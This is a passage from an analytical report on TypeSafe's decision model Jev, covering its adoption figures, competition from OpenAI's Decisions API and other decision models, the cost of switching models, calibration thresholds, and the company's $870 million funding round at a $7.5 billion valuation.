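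Botmonster Tech reported that in five days developers had built more than 3,000 GitHub repositories (published code projects) exploring Jev. The number shows a lot of interest but is a poor measure of use. One person can publish several repositories in an afternoon, especially with an AI agent writing the code, and a repository may contain anything from a ten-line experiment to a finished product. A search for the model's name would also find projects that only mention it.

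Botmonster Tech gave more weight to what the resellers did. Jev's requests didn't fit the format that most AI services had copied from OpenAI, so Vercel and OpenRouter, another gateway, each built a new type of endpoint (the address to which a program sends its requests) for it within a week. Building an endpoint takes engineering time, so the new endpoints are better evidence that the gateways expected lasting demand. They probably helped TypeSafe's competitors too. Vercel gave its endpoint the general name "evaluation-model", and both gateways now sell Microsoft's decision model as well as Jev.

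### Three figures for the Fortune 500

TypeSafe wrote in its funding announcement of 9 October that "a third of the Fortune 500 are getting their Jev on". Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that led the investment, put the share at 25%. The figure in a post on X was 29.4%.

These shares correspond to about 167, 125 and 147 companies. All three figures could be correct if they were counted on different days or with different definitions of a user. The definition matters most, since TypeSafe's joking phrase could cover anything from a signed contract to one engineer who opened an account with a work email address.

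A large company can easily count as a user under the loosest definition. If each of the 500 companies had 50,000 employees, and one employee in 100,000 signed up, spread at random across the companies, there would be only 250 sign-ups. Yet about 39% of the companies would have at least one, which is a larger share than TypeSafe announced.

None of the three figures allows a comparison with OpenAI. Most of the Fortune 500 probably had someone using an OpenAI product before September. A company with an OpenAI account could try the Decisions API without finding a new supplier. By the same loose standard, OpenAI's service might have reached as many Fortune 500 companies within days of its public beta.

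### From trial to production

A company relies on a model in production when its ordinary business depends on the model's answers. The shop from the earlier examples would be relying on Jev if Jev sent each new ticket to a team and nobody checked the confident answers, whereas testing Jev on 100 old tickets would only be a trial.

TypeSafe said in the same announcement that Jev had already saved customers millions of dollars in production. If this is true, some companies were using Jev in production within 24 days of its release. But Jev is so cheap that even modest use can save a lot of money. In TypeSafe's launch tests, as reported by Botmonster Tech, Jev and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 got the same accuracy score, but a case cost $0.0004 with Jev and $0.1174 with Sonnet 5. At those prices, a customer that switched from Sonnet 5 to Jev would save $2 million after about 17 million cases,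 and would pay TypeSafe only about $6,800 for those cases.

The claim also depends on what customers would have done without Jev. Companies that switched from Sonnet 5 spent less than before, but those that started new projects with Jev might never have agreed to pay for Sonnet 5, in which case they saved nothing.

Few named companies have described such use in public. Simplify's *TypeSafe AI*, a profile on a job-search site, says that Workday, which makes personnel and accounting software, integrated Jev to assemble parts of its user interface. Jev picks from as many as 255 ready-made components in under half a second, so the user sees a screen assembled on the spot, although the model has written none of it. But a job site's summary is a weak source, and "integrated" could mean anything from a demonstration to a feature that every customer uses.

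Vendors' customer stories also sometimes leave it unclear whether a customer was testing a product or using it in production. Box's result for the Decisions API, for example, came from an evaluation of 30 certificates. Datadog's engineer said the service was already helping to score commands, which suggests regular use. The clearest case of a decision model replacing a text model in daily work is Amazon's internal ticketing system, but Amazon used its own model there, not Jev.

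Production use also requires a dependable service. In September, TypeSafe limited customers to 1,200 requests a minute and warned that it could change the limit without notice. The shop's million tickets a month would fit easily, since they average fewer than one every two seconds. A marketplace checking a million old listings, one per request, would need about 14 hours. For a business that can't stop sorting its mail, the possibility of a sudden change is a bigger problem than the limit itself. OpenAI had an advantage in dependability from 22 October, when it made its service generally available.

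Vercel wrote that the next test was whether the early adoption would last. It could find out by counting the paid teams that sent requests to Jev in every week of November, and doing the same for the other decision models it sells. If one in five of the first day's teams had stayed, regular users would make up about 2.6% of paid teams. That would be a good result for a new company, though far below the 13% that used Jev on the first day.

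### What developers built

Voss wrote in *Will TypeSafe's Jev Change How We Build AI Applications?* (2026) that the AI community was "in uproar" in the week after the launch. Many of the first projects were small. Shao mentioned programs that sorted email, spotted writing mistakes and played games.

Copes, who teaches programming online, called Jev a smart `if` statement. An `if` statement tells a program which of two actions to take. Its condition must normally be something code can calculate, such as whether an order exceeds $100, but with Jev it can be a judgment, such as whether a message sounds angry. He planned to use Jev to sort sponsors' inquiries and replies to his newsletter, to route tasks before starting a coding agent, and to check an agent's commands before they run.

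His sample code for sponsors sends a price list automatically if Jev gives a probability above 0.9 that the message is a sponsorship inquiry and classifies the product as a developer tool. Every other message waits for a manual reply. The threshold formula given earlier sets the cutoff at 0.9 when a mistake is ten times as bad as a manual check. That ratio seems reasonable for a price list, since a stranger who receives one by mistake can ignore it.

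The same threshold would be too low for the agent's commands. If deleting the wrong files is 1,000 times as bad as asking a person, the threshold should be 0.999. In Islam's banking test, 2.5% of the answers to which Jev gave a probability of 1.0 were wrong. A developer could still use Jev to stop commands that look dangerous, but its approval isn't reliable enough to replace the other safeguards.

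Developer tools for OpenAI's service appeared almost as soon as the public beta opened on 6 October. Willison, who called the service "Jev-style", wrote plugins for it and for Jev that both work with the command-line program LLM. Users can send the same question to either service by changing the model name.

Ganglani published a tutorial for the Decisions API on 7 October, with three patterns for controlling the API's cost: gating, batching and escalating. Gating generally means using a cheap check to decide whether to run an expensive step, and batching generally means combining several pieces of work in one request. Escalating means sending uncertain cases to a stronger model or a person.

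With escalation, the bill depends mostly on the share of cases the cheaper model passes on. At the costs in TypeSafe's launch tests, a company that sends every case to Jev and then 10% of them to Sonnet 5 pays about 1.2 cents per case, compared with 11.7 cents if Sonnet 5 handles everything. If Jev were free, the average would fall by only 0.04 cents, while escalating 5% of cases instead of 10% would cut it nearly in half. For developers who use this pattern, the price difference between Jev and the Decisions API therefore matters less than which of them can safely handle more cases without escalation.

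### Reasons to choose one service over the other

When the beta opened, Willison saw two main differences. OpenAI's API accepted images, and Jev cost less. Both differences narrowed within weeks. Saha and Husain's test on rental conversations then gave developers a reason to prefer OpenAI for broad questions about long texts.

Most developer complaints about Jev were about what TypeSafe kept private. Using OpenAI's service instead doesn't solve this, because customers can't inspect GPT-6 Luna's weights either. Developers who care most about openness have more reason to choose Clef or Strands Decider.

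There is better evidence that Jev influenced other products than that it led in use. According to Handa, it prompted OpenAI to create its service, and Cloudflare copied its request format. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, included its own version of a TypeSafe benchmark in the second edition of its Decision Index, published on 8 November. This index is separate from the 38-benchmark index described earlier.

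Despite its influence, Jev did not stay at the top. The three leading decision models in the new index were Drex Max from Nace AI, GLiDE from Fastino Labs and Mammoth from Baseten, all within a point of each other. A million of the index's tasks cost between $14, with a model called Celeris, and $859, with Clef. Developers who had chosen between two services in early October now had many more to consider, and the similar interfaces made them easier to try.

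### The cost of switching

Some tools hide the remaining differences between services. TanStack, a group of open-source libraries for web developers, provides a function called `decide()`. In TanStack's example, a program passes the function a customer's complaint about a double charge and an "adapter", a piece of code that connects it to a particular service and model. The developer writes a yes/no question as a `boolean`, the usual programming term, and the adapter translates it into the format the service requires. To try another supported model, the developer changes the adapter or the model's name without changing the rest of the program.

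Without such a tool, moving from Jev to the Decisions API takes a little more work. The developer needs an OpenAI account and has to send requests to a new address. A "noul" becomes a "predicate", and the program has to read the probability from a different field. Copes's code reads it from `noul`, while OpenAI's service returns it in `probability`. A programmer could probably make these changes in an hour or two, and a coding agent could make them faster.

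The program will then run, but it may not make the same decisions. Models differ in how they respond to the wording of a question, even when the meaning is unchanged. Artificial Analysis measures this by asking 120 questions in several forms. It reorders the options, swaps their labels or negates a yes/no question, then checks how much the probabilities change.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.96 that a customer is asking for a refund. If the developer instead asks whether the customer is *not* asking for a refund, the model should return 0.04. If it returns 0.15, the implied probability of a refund request is only 0.85. A shop with a threshold of 0.95 would handle the message automatically under the first wording and send it to a person under the second.

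Wording that a team has refined for months on Jev may therefore work less well on another model. The option for cases that fit no other option needs particular care, because a model may choose it more or less readily depending on whether the shop calls it "other", "none of these" or "not enough information". In two of its tests, Artificial Analysis rotates through ten ways of saying "I don't know" so that no model benefits from the choice of phrase.

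The team should finalize the wording of its questions before it chooses a new threshold, since changing a question can change the probabilities. Keeping the old threshold with a new model is dangerous because mistakes can increase without any obvious failure. Suppose the shop acts on answers above 0.95, and Jev settles 700 of every 1,000 tickets with seven mistakes. A model that gives higher probabilities might settle 850 with 34 mistakes. The staff would have fewer tickets to check, so the change might look like a success until customers complained. At $20 per mistake and $1 per check, the cost would rise from $440 to $830 per 1,000 tickets.

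The same thing can happen to a customer who never chooses to switch, because Netlify's integration uses `jev-latest` unless the developer specifies a version.

Labeling is usually the largest cost of switching models carefully. In the test described earlier, the shop would pay staff $1,500 to label 1,500 tickets. Moving from OpenAI to Jev would save it $116 per million requests without caching, so at a million tickets a month, the savings would cover the labeling in about 13 months. The shop can reuse the labels to test other models, and each test costs less than a dollar at most of the prices listed earlier, plus some engineering time. It needs to add newer tickets now and then, because its products and its customers' problems change.

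Teams can leave TypeSafe or OpenAI quickly, but they need a set of labeled cases to know whether the new service makes more mistakes. A team that chose its first threshold properly already has such a set.

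## How investors valued TypeSafe as rivals appeared

On 9 October 2026, three days after OpenAI opened the Decisions API in beta, TypeSafe announced that it had raised $870 million at a valuation of $7.5 billion. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and Sequoia Capital, DCVC and a group of individual investors joined it. Martin Casado, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, took a seat on TypeSafe's board. TypeSafe called fundraising announcements "incredibly boring" and put the amount, the valuation and Casado's appointment in a footnote.

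This was the company's second round. DCVC had led the first, a $40 million seed round that TypeSafe announced when it released Jev. PitchBook, which collects data on private companies, gives a valuation of $200 million for that round. TypeSafe's value therefore rose 37.5-fold between the rounds, but probably over more than 24 days, because startups often wait months to announce a seed round and TypeSafe had been working in private since 2024.

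If the $7.5 billion valuation includes the new money, the new investors bought 11.6% of the company. If it doesn't, TypeSafe is worth $8.37 billion after the investment, and they bought 10.4%. Either way, the seed investors have done very well on paper. If they paid $40 million for a fifth of the company, their stake would be worth about $1.3 billion even at the lower valuation of $7.5 billion, after the new shares reduced it to 17.7%.

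The funding and the rival launches overlapped:

| Date in 2026 | TypeSafe | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 15 September | Releases Jev and makes its seed round public | |
| Later in September | Reportedly starts talks on raising $1 billion or more | |
| 29 September | | OpenAI announces the Decisions API |
| 1 October | | Amazon and Cloudflare release decision models |
| 6 October | | OpenAI opens its public beta |
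| 9 October | Announces $870 million at a $7.5 billion valuation | Microsoft releases its first decision model |
| 22 October | | OpenAI makes its service generally available |

### The earlier talks at more than $10 billion

TypeSafe had "started to talk" to investors about raising $1 billion or more at a valuation of more than $10 billion, according to The Information's *Jev Fervor Leads to Talk of Big Valuation Boost*, a September newsletter. TypeSafe ended up raising less money at a valuation about a quarter lower, and OpenAI had entered the market in the meantime. The evidence doesn't show that OpenAI's launch caused the lower valuation.

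An investor who mentions $10 billion in early talks may not have studied the company's accounts and can still walk away. A founder may also turn down the highest bid because it comes with worse terms. For example, some investors ask to get back twice their money before anyone else is paid if the company is sold. On an $870 million investment, they would take the first $1.74 billion of any sale. A lower valuation without that clause could be better for the founders and staff. TypeSafe has not published its terms.

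TypeSafe did not say when it agreed the terms, and the press reports of 9 and 10 October don't give a date. Lawyers usually need some time after an agreement on price to finish the contracts, so the two sides may have settled on $7.5 billion before 6 October, or even before OpenAI's first announcement on 29 September.

Two pieces of evidence suggest that Andreessen Horowitz was interested early. 潘's Chinese summary of Bloomberg's report, *a16z领投，AI决策模型Jev爆火数周即完成8.7亿融资，估值75亿美元*, relays Almeida's account that investors got in touch after Jev's launch video went viral, and that the deal followed quickly. Casado and Ben Horowitz, one of the firm's founders, also recorded a podcast with Almeida. 龙 summarized their conversation in *Jev创始人：“造产品、不造神”，追求“极致可靠性”，Jev将逆转“软件灭绝论”* on the morning of 29 September in China (the evening of 28 September in San Francisco), before OpenAI announced its service.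 The podcast does not show that the firm had committed to invest by then, and the firm could still have bargained over the price afterwards.

Even if the two sides agreed the price in October, news other than OpenAI's launch could have lowered it. Amazon and Cloudflare had begun giving away the weights of their own decision models on 1 October. OpenAI's entry could also have made investors more confident by suggesting that there was a market for decision models. Shao called it perhaps the clearest sign that TypeSafe was on to something. An offer that an investor cut after one of OpenAI's two dates would be better evidence that OpenAI lowered the price, but no such offer has come to light.

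### The backers' case

Casado compared TypeSafe to Cursor, a programming tool that Andreessen Horowitz backed early and SpaceX bought for $60 billion in 2026. According to 潘's summary, Casado argues that Cursor helped developers produce more software, and that TypeSafe will help them build better software at lower cost. He also said the industry had a "Jev-shaped" gap, because developers told him they had long been trying to do what Jev does but doing it badly.

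The Cursor comparison is somewhat persuasive, because Cursor became very valuable even though it relied heavily on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both went on to sell their own coding tools. But Cursor is only one success, chosen by an investor who profited from it. Programmers also work in Cursor all day and get used to it, whereas they can replace the few lines of code that call Jev in an afternoon.

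Andreessen Horowitz put the most money into the round and had previously invested in OpenAI (杨, 2026, *决策模型 Jev 爆火，开发商 TypeSafe AI 估值已达 75 亿美元*). The firm may believe that TypeSafe can compete successfully with OpenAI, or it may simply want a share of whichever company wins.

Investors could also point to early growth. TypeSafe told Bloomberg that Jev had passed a million users within days and was processing trillions of tokens a day. TypeSafe has not disclosed its revenue, and neither its claim about the Fortune 500 nor these usage figures show how much anyone pays.

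The token count gives a rough estimate of revenue. At Jev's list price, a trillion input tokens bring in $42,000. If "trillions" means five trillion a day, revenue would be about $77 million a year and the valuation would be 98 times that. The multiple would be about 245 at two trillion a day and 54 at nine trillion. Free credits and discounts would reduce revenue and raise these multiples.

To bring the multiple down to 20, which is still high for a software company, TypeSafe would have to process about 24 trillion tokens a day at its present price. If competition forced it to halve the price, it would need to process about 49 trillion. The investors are therefore betting that demand for decisions will grow faster than their price falls, which is the effect that gave Jev its name.

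Almeida also said that Jev is profitable after operating costs. This could mean only that customers pay more than it costs to run the model, excluding the cost of training the next one. It could also be true in a stricter sense, because TypeSafe has just over 20 employees. If each cost $500,000 a year, payroll would be little more than $10 million.

### Almeida's argument about reliability

The podcast contains a more technical argument for the company. Andreessen Horowitz presents the conversation as an attempt to explain why so little has been automated when AI has become so capable. Almeida gave the example of customer service. He said OpenAI had been trying to automate its own since 2020 and still had not succeeded, despite a strong financial incentive. He thinks the models are intelligent enough, but they write prose for people, while software needs structured answers.

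He readily agreed that Jev is a classifier, but he thinks competitors will struggle to copy its reliability. In 龙's summary, reliability covers more than staying online. Jev should be about equally intelligent on every call, and developers should be able to trust it to do what they mean without first trying it on sample queries. He added that TypeSafe could have released Jev earlier but held it back to make it reliable in this sense.

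Almeida told Bloomberg that a model that is Einstein 95% of the time and Mr Bean the other 5% is useless for automation. If a process needs ten decisions in a row and each has an independent 95% chance of being sound, all ten will be sound only about 60% of the time. At 99% each, that rises to about 90%.

But Jev doesn't yet meet this standard. Islam found errors even at its highest confidence, and a developer who relied on it without trying sample queries would have learned about them from customers. Almeida's argument also explains why companies would pay for reliability, but it is a weaker explanation of why OpenAI, which has served large companies for years, couldn't provide it.

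Almeida's view of who will buy Jev matters more to the valuation. Investors had marked down subscription software companies, fearing that customers would use coding agents to write their own software. Almeida expects these companies to be among the main winners. They know which parts of their customers' work are worth automating, and they can put Jev into products those customers already use. A few large software companies could supply much of the volume TypeSafe needs. But a company that sends billions of requests also has the most to gain from running an open-weight model on its own servers, and it probably has the engineers to do it.

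### Plans for the money

TypeSafe intends to spend the money on hiring, wider deployment and computing power, according to 杨. It also plans to extend the System One series and add features for large companies. Deutscher (2026) notes in *Jev creator TypeSafe closes $870M round at $7.5B valuation* that the company has not specified these features. Such features often include records of who used a service and finer control over employees' access.

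The round works out at more than $40 million per employee. If TypeSafe's spending rose to $100 million a year, the money would last more than eight years even without revenue. Training very large models could use it up much sooner, but TypeSafe does not plan to compete with the big laboratories on raw intelligence. Its manifesto, *Composable AI*, argues that existing models have long been intelligent enough to create great economic value, and that the hard part is building software on them. The company's slogan is "Build Prod, Not God", where "prod" is programmers' slang for software in everyday use.

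Computing power is a more immediate need. TypeSafe relied on Modal Labs, a company that runs AI models for others, to handle the surge in demand after the launch. Amazon, which was giving away a competing model by 2026, had supported TypeSafe in 2024. Its cloud division chose TypeSafe and 79 other startups from more than 4,700 applicants for a program that offered each up to $1 million in computing credits, according to AI Engineer.

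### A feature or a business

On 23 October, the day after OpenAI made its service generally available, the technology consultant Shelly Palmer suggested that Jev is a feature a large laboratory can add to its existing products. Programmers on the discussion site Hacker News had made much the same objection when TypeSafe announced the round. According to a summary of that discussion reproduced by Simplify, one commenter asked how a product that others had duplicated within days could be worth $7 billion. Another thought TypeSafe had good engineers and very strong marketing, but no "moat", meaning nothing to keep competitors out.

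A useful feature can still be a poor business. If the online shop already pays OpenAI for a chatbot, it can start sorting its tickets with the Decisions API without a new contract or another security review. OpenAI can accept little or no profit on those decisions if they keep the shop buying its other models, but TypeSafe has no other models to sell. The speed of OpenAI's entry also supports Palmer's argument, since Handa's team only had to adapt a model it already had.

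TypeSafe trained Jev specifically for decisions, while OpenAI reused a general model. So far the evidence suggests that TypeSafe's training did not produce clearly better probabilities, since OpenAI's service did better than Jev in Saha and Husain's test. If it had, OpenAI would have to do similar work to catch up.

Jev's lower price is a better reply to OpenAI, at least for customers who can't use caching. Jack & Jill, a recruitment marketplace, uses Jev to score 6,000 candidates for each open job and passes the best 2,000 to a second model. It previously used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite for the first step. According to TypeSafe figures reported by AI Engineer, the switch cut the token cost of scoring 1,000 candidates from about 76 cents to 9 cents. At those rates, scoring 6,000 candidates would cost about $4 less per job.

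Before switching from Gemini to Jev, Jack & Jill tested both models on the same candidates for 150 jobs. Jev's shortlists kept 94.6% of the people whom hiring managers later asked to meet, and Gemini's kept 93.9%, a difference that could be chance. The company therefore got the same quality for 88% less, but it saves only about $4 per job, and TypeSafe earns about 54 cents. TypeSafe would need nearly two million such jobs to take in $1 million. Jev's low price wins customers from text models, but it also makes a $7.5 billion valuation hard to justify. It offers little protection against Microsoft and Cloudflare, whose cheapest models cost no more.

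TypeSafe's focus may matter more than its price. The Decisions API is a small part of OpenAI's business, and OpenAI has shut down a classification service before, so a company that builds its operations around the API has to consider that OpenAI could shut it down too. TypeSafe can't drop decision models without giving up its business. It could still run out of money or accept a takeover, but the new funding makes running out of money unlikely for several years.

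Some customers will also want to avoid relying on one supplier. If the shop's chatbot and its ticket sorting both run on OpenAI's models, an outage stops both and a price rise affects both. A company that uses an OpenAI agent to repair its servers might prefer another company's model to check the agent's commands, since two models from the same laboratory may miss the same errors. These are reasons to buy from someone other than OpenAI, but not necessarily from TypeSafe, since an open-weight model offers more independence.

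The "feature" objection was wrong about Dropbox, the file-storage company. Steve Jobs reportedly told its founders that they had a feature, not a product, but Dropbox went on to earn more than $2 billion a year even though Apple, Google and Microsoft offered storage of their own. Dropbox's customers, however, would have to move years of files to leave, while Jev's customers have only an account with TypeSafe. TypeSafe will have to keep winning on quality or price unless it finds something that makes customers stay, perhaps in the wider set of tools it has promised developers.

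### TypeSafe since OpenAI's launch

Almeida does not seem to have answered OpenAI directly in public. He said on the podcast that a competitor who doesn't understand reliability will find Jev hard to copy, but that was before OpenAI's announcement. TypeSafe's funding post, published three days after the beta opened, doesn't mention OpenAI. In interviews that week, Almeida talked about the industry as a whole. He told Shao that AI had a "massive over-promise under-deliver issue" and that he wanted to prevent an "AI winter", a period in which disappointed investors and customers give up on the technology. He said starting a company "just happened to be the most effective way to do that". He told Bloomberg that TypeSafe would restore trust in AI with reliable, affordable products, including updates over the following months. The first update, Jev 1.14.0, came out on 14 October.

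In November, Simplify still listed only the two rounds, totaling $910 million. As of early December, there is no sign of another round, a takeover or a published revenue figure. The latest known valuation, $7.5 billion, dates from Jev's fourth week on the market, before OpenAI's full release and before Amazon and Microsoft replaced their first decision models with better ones.
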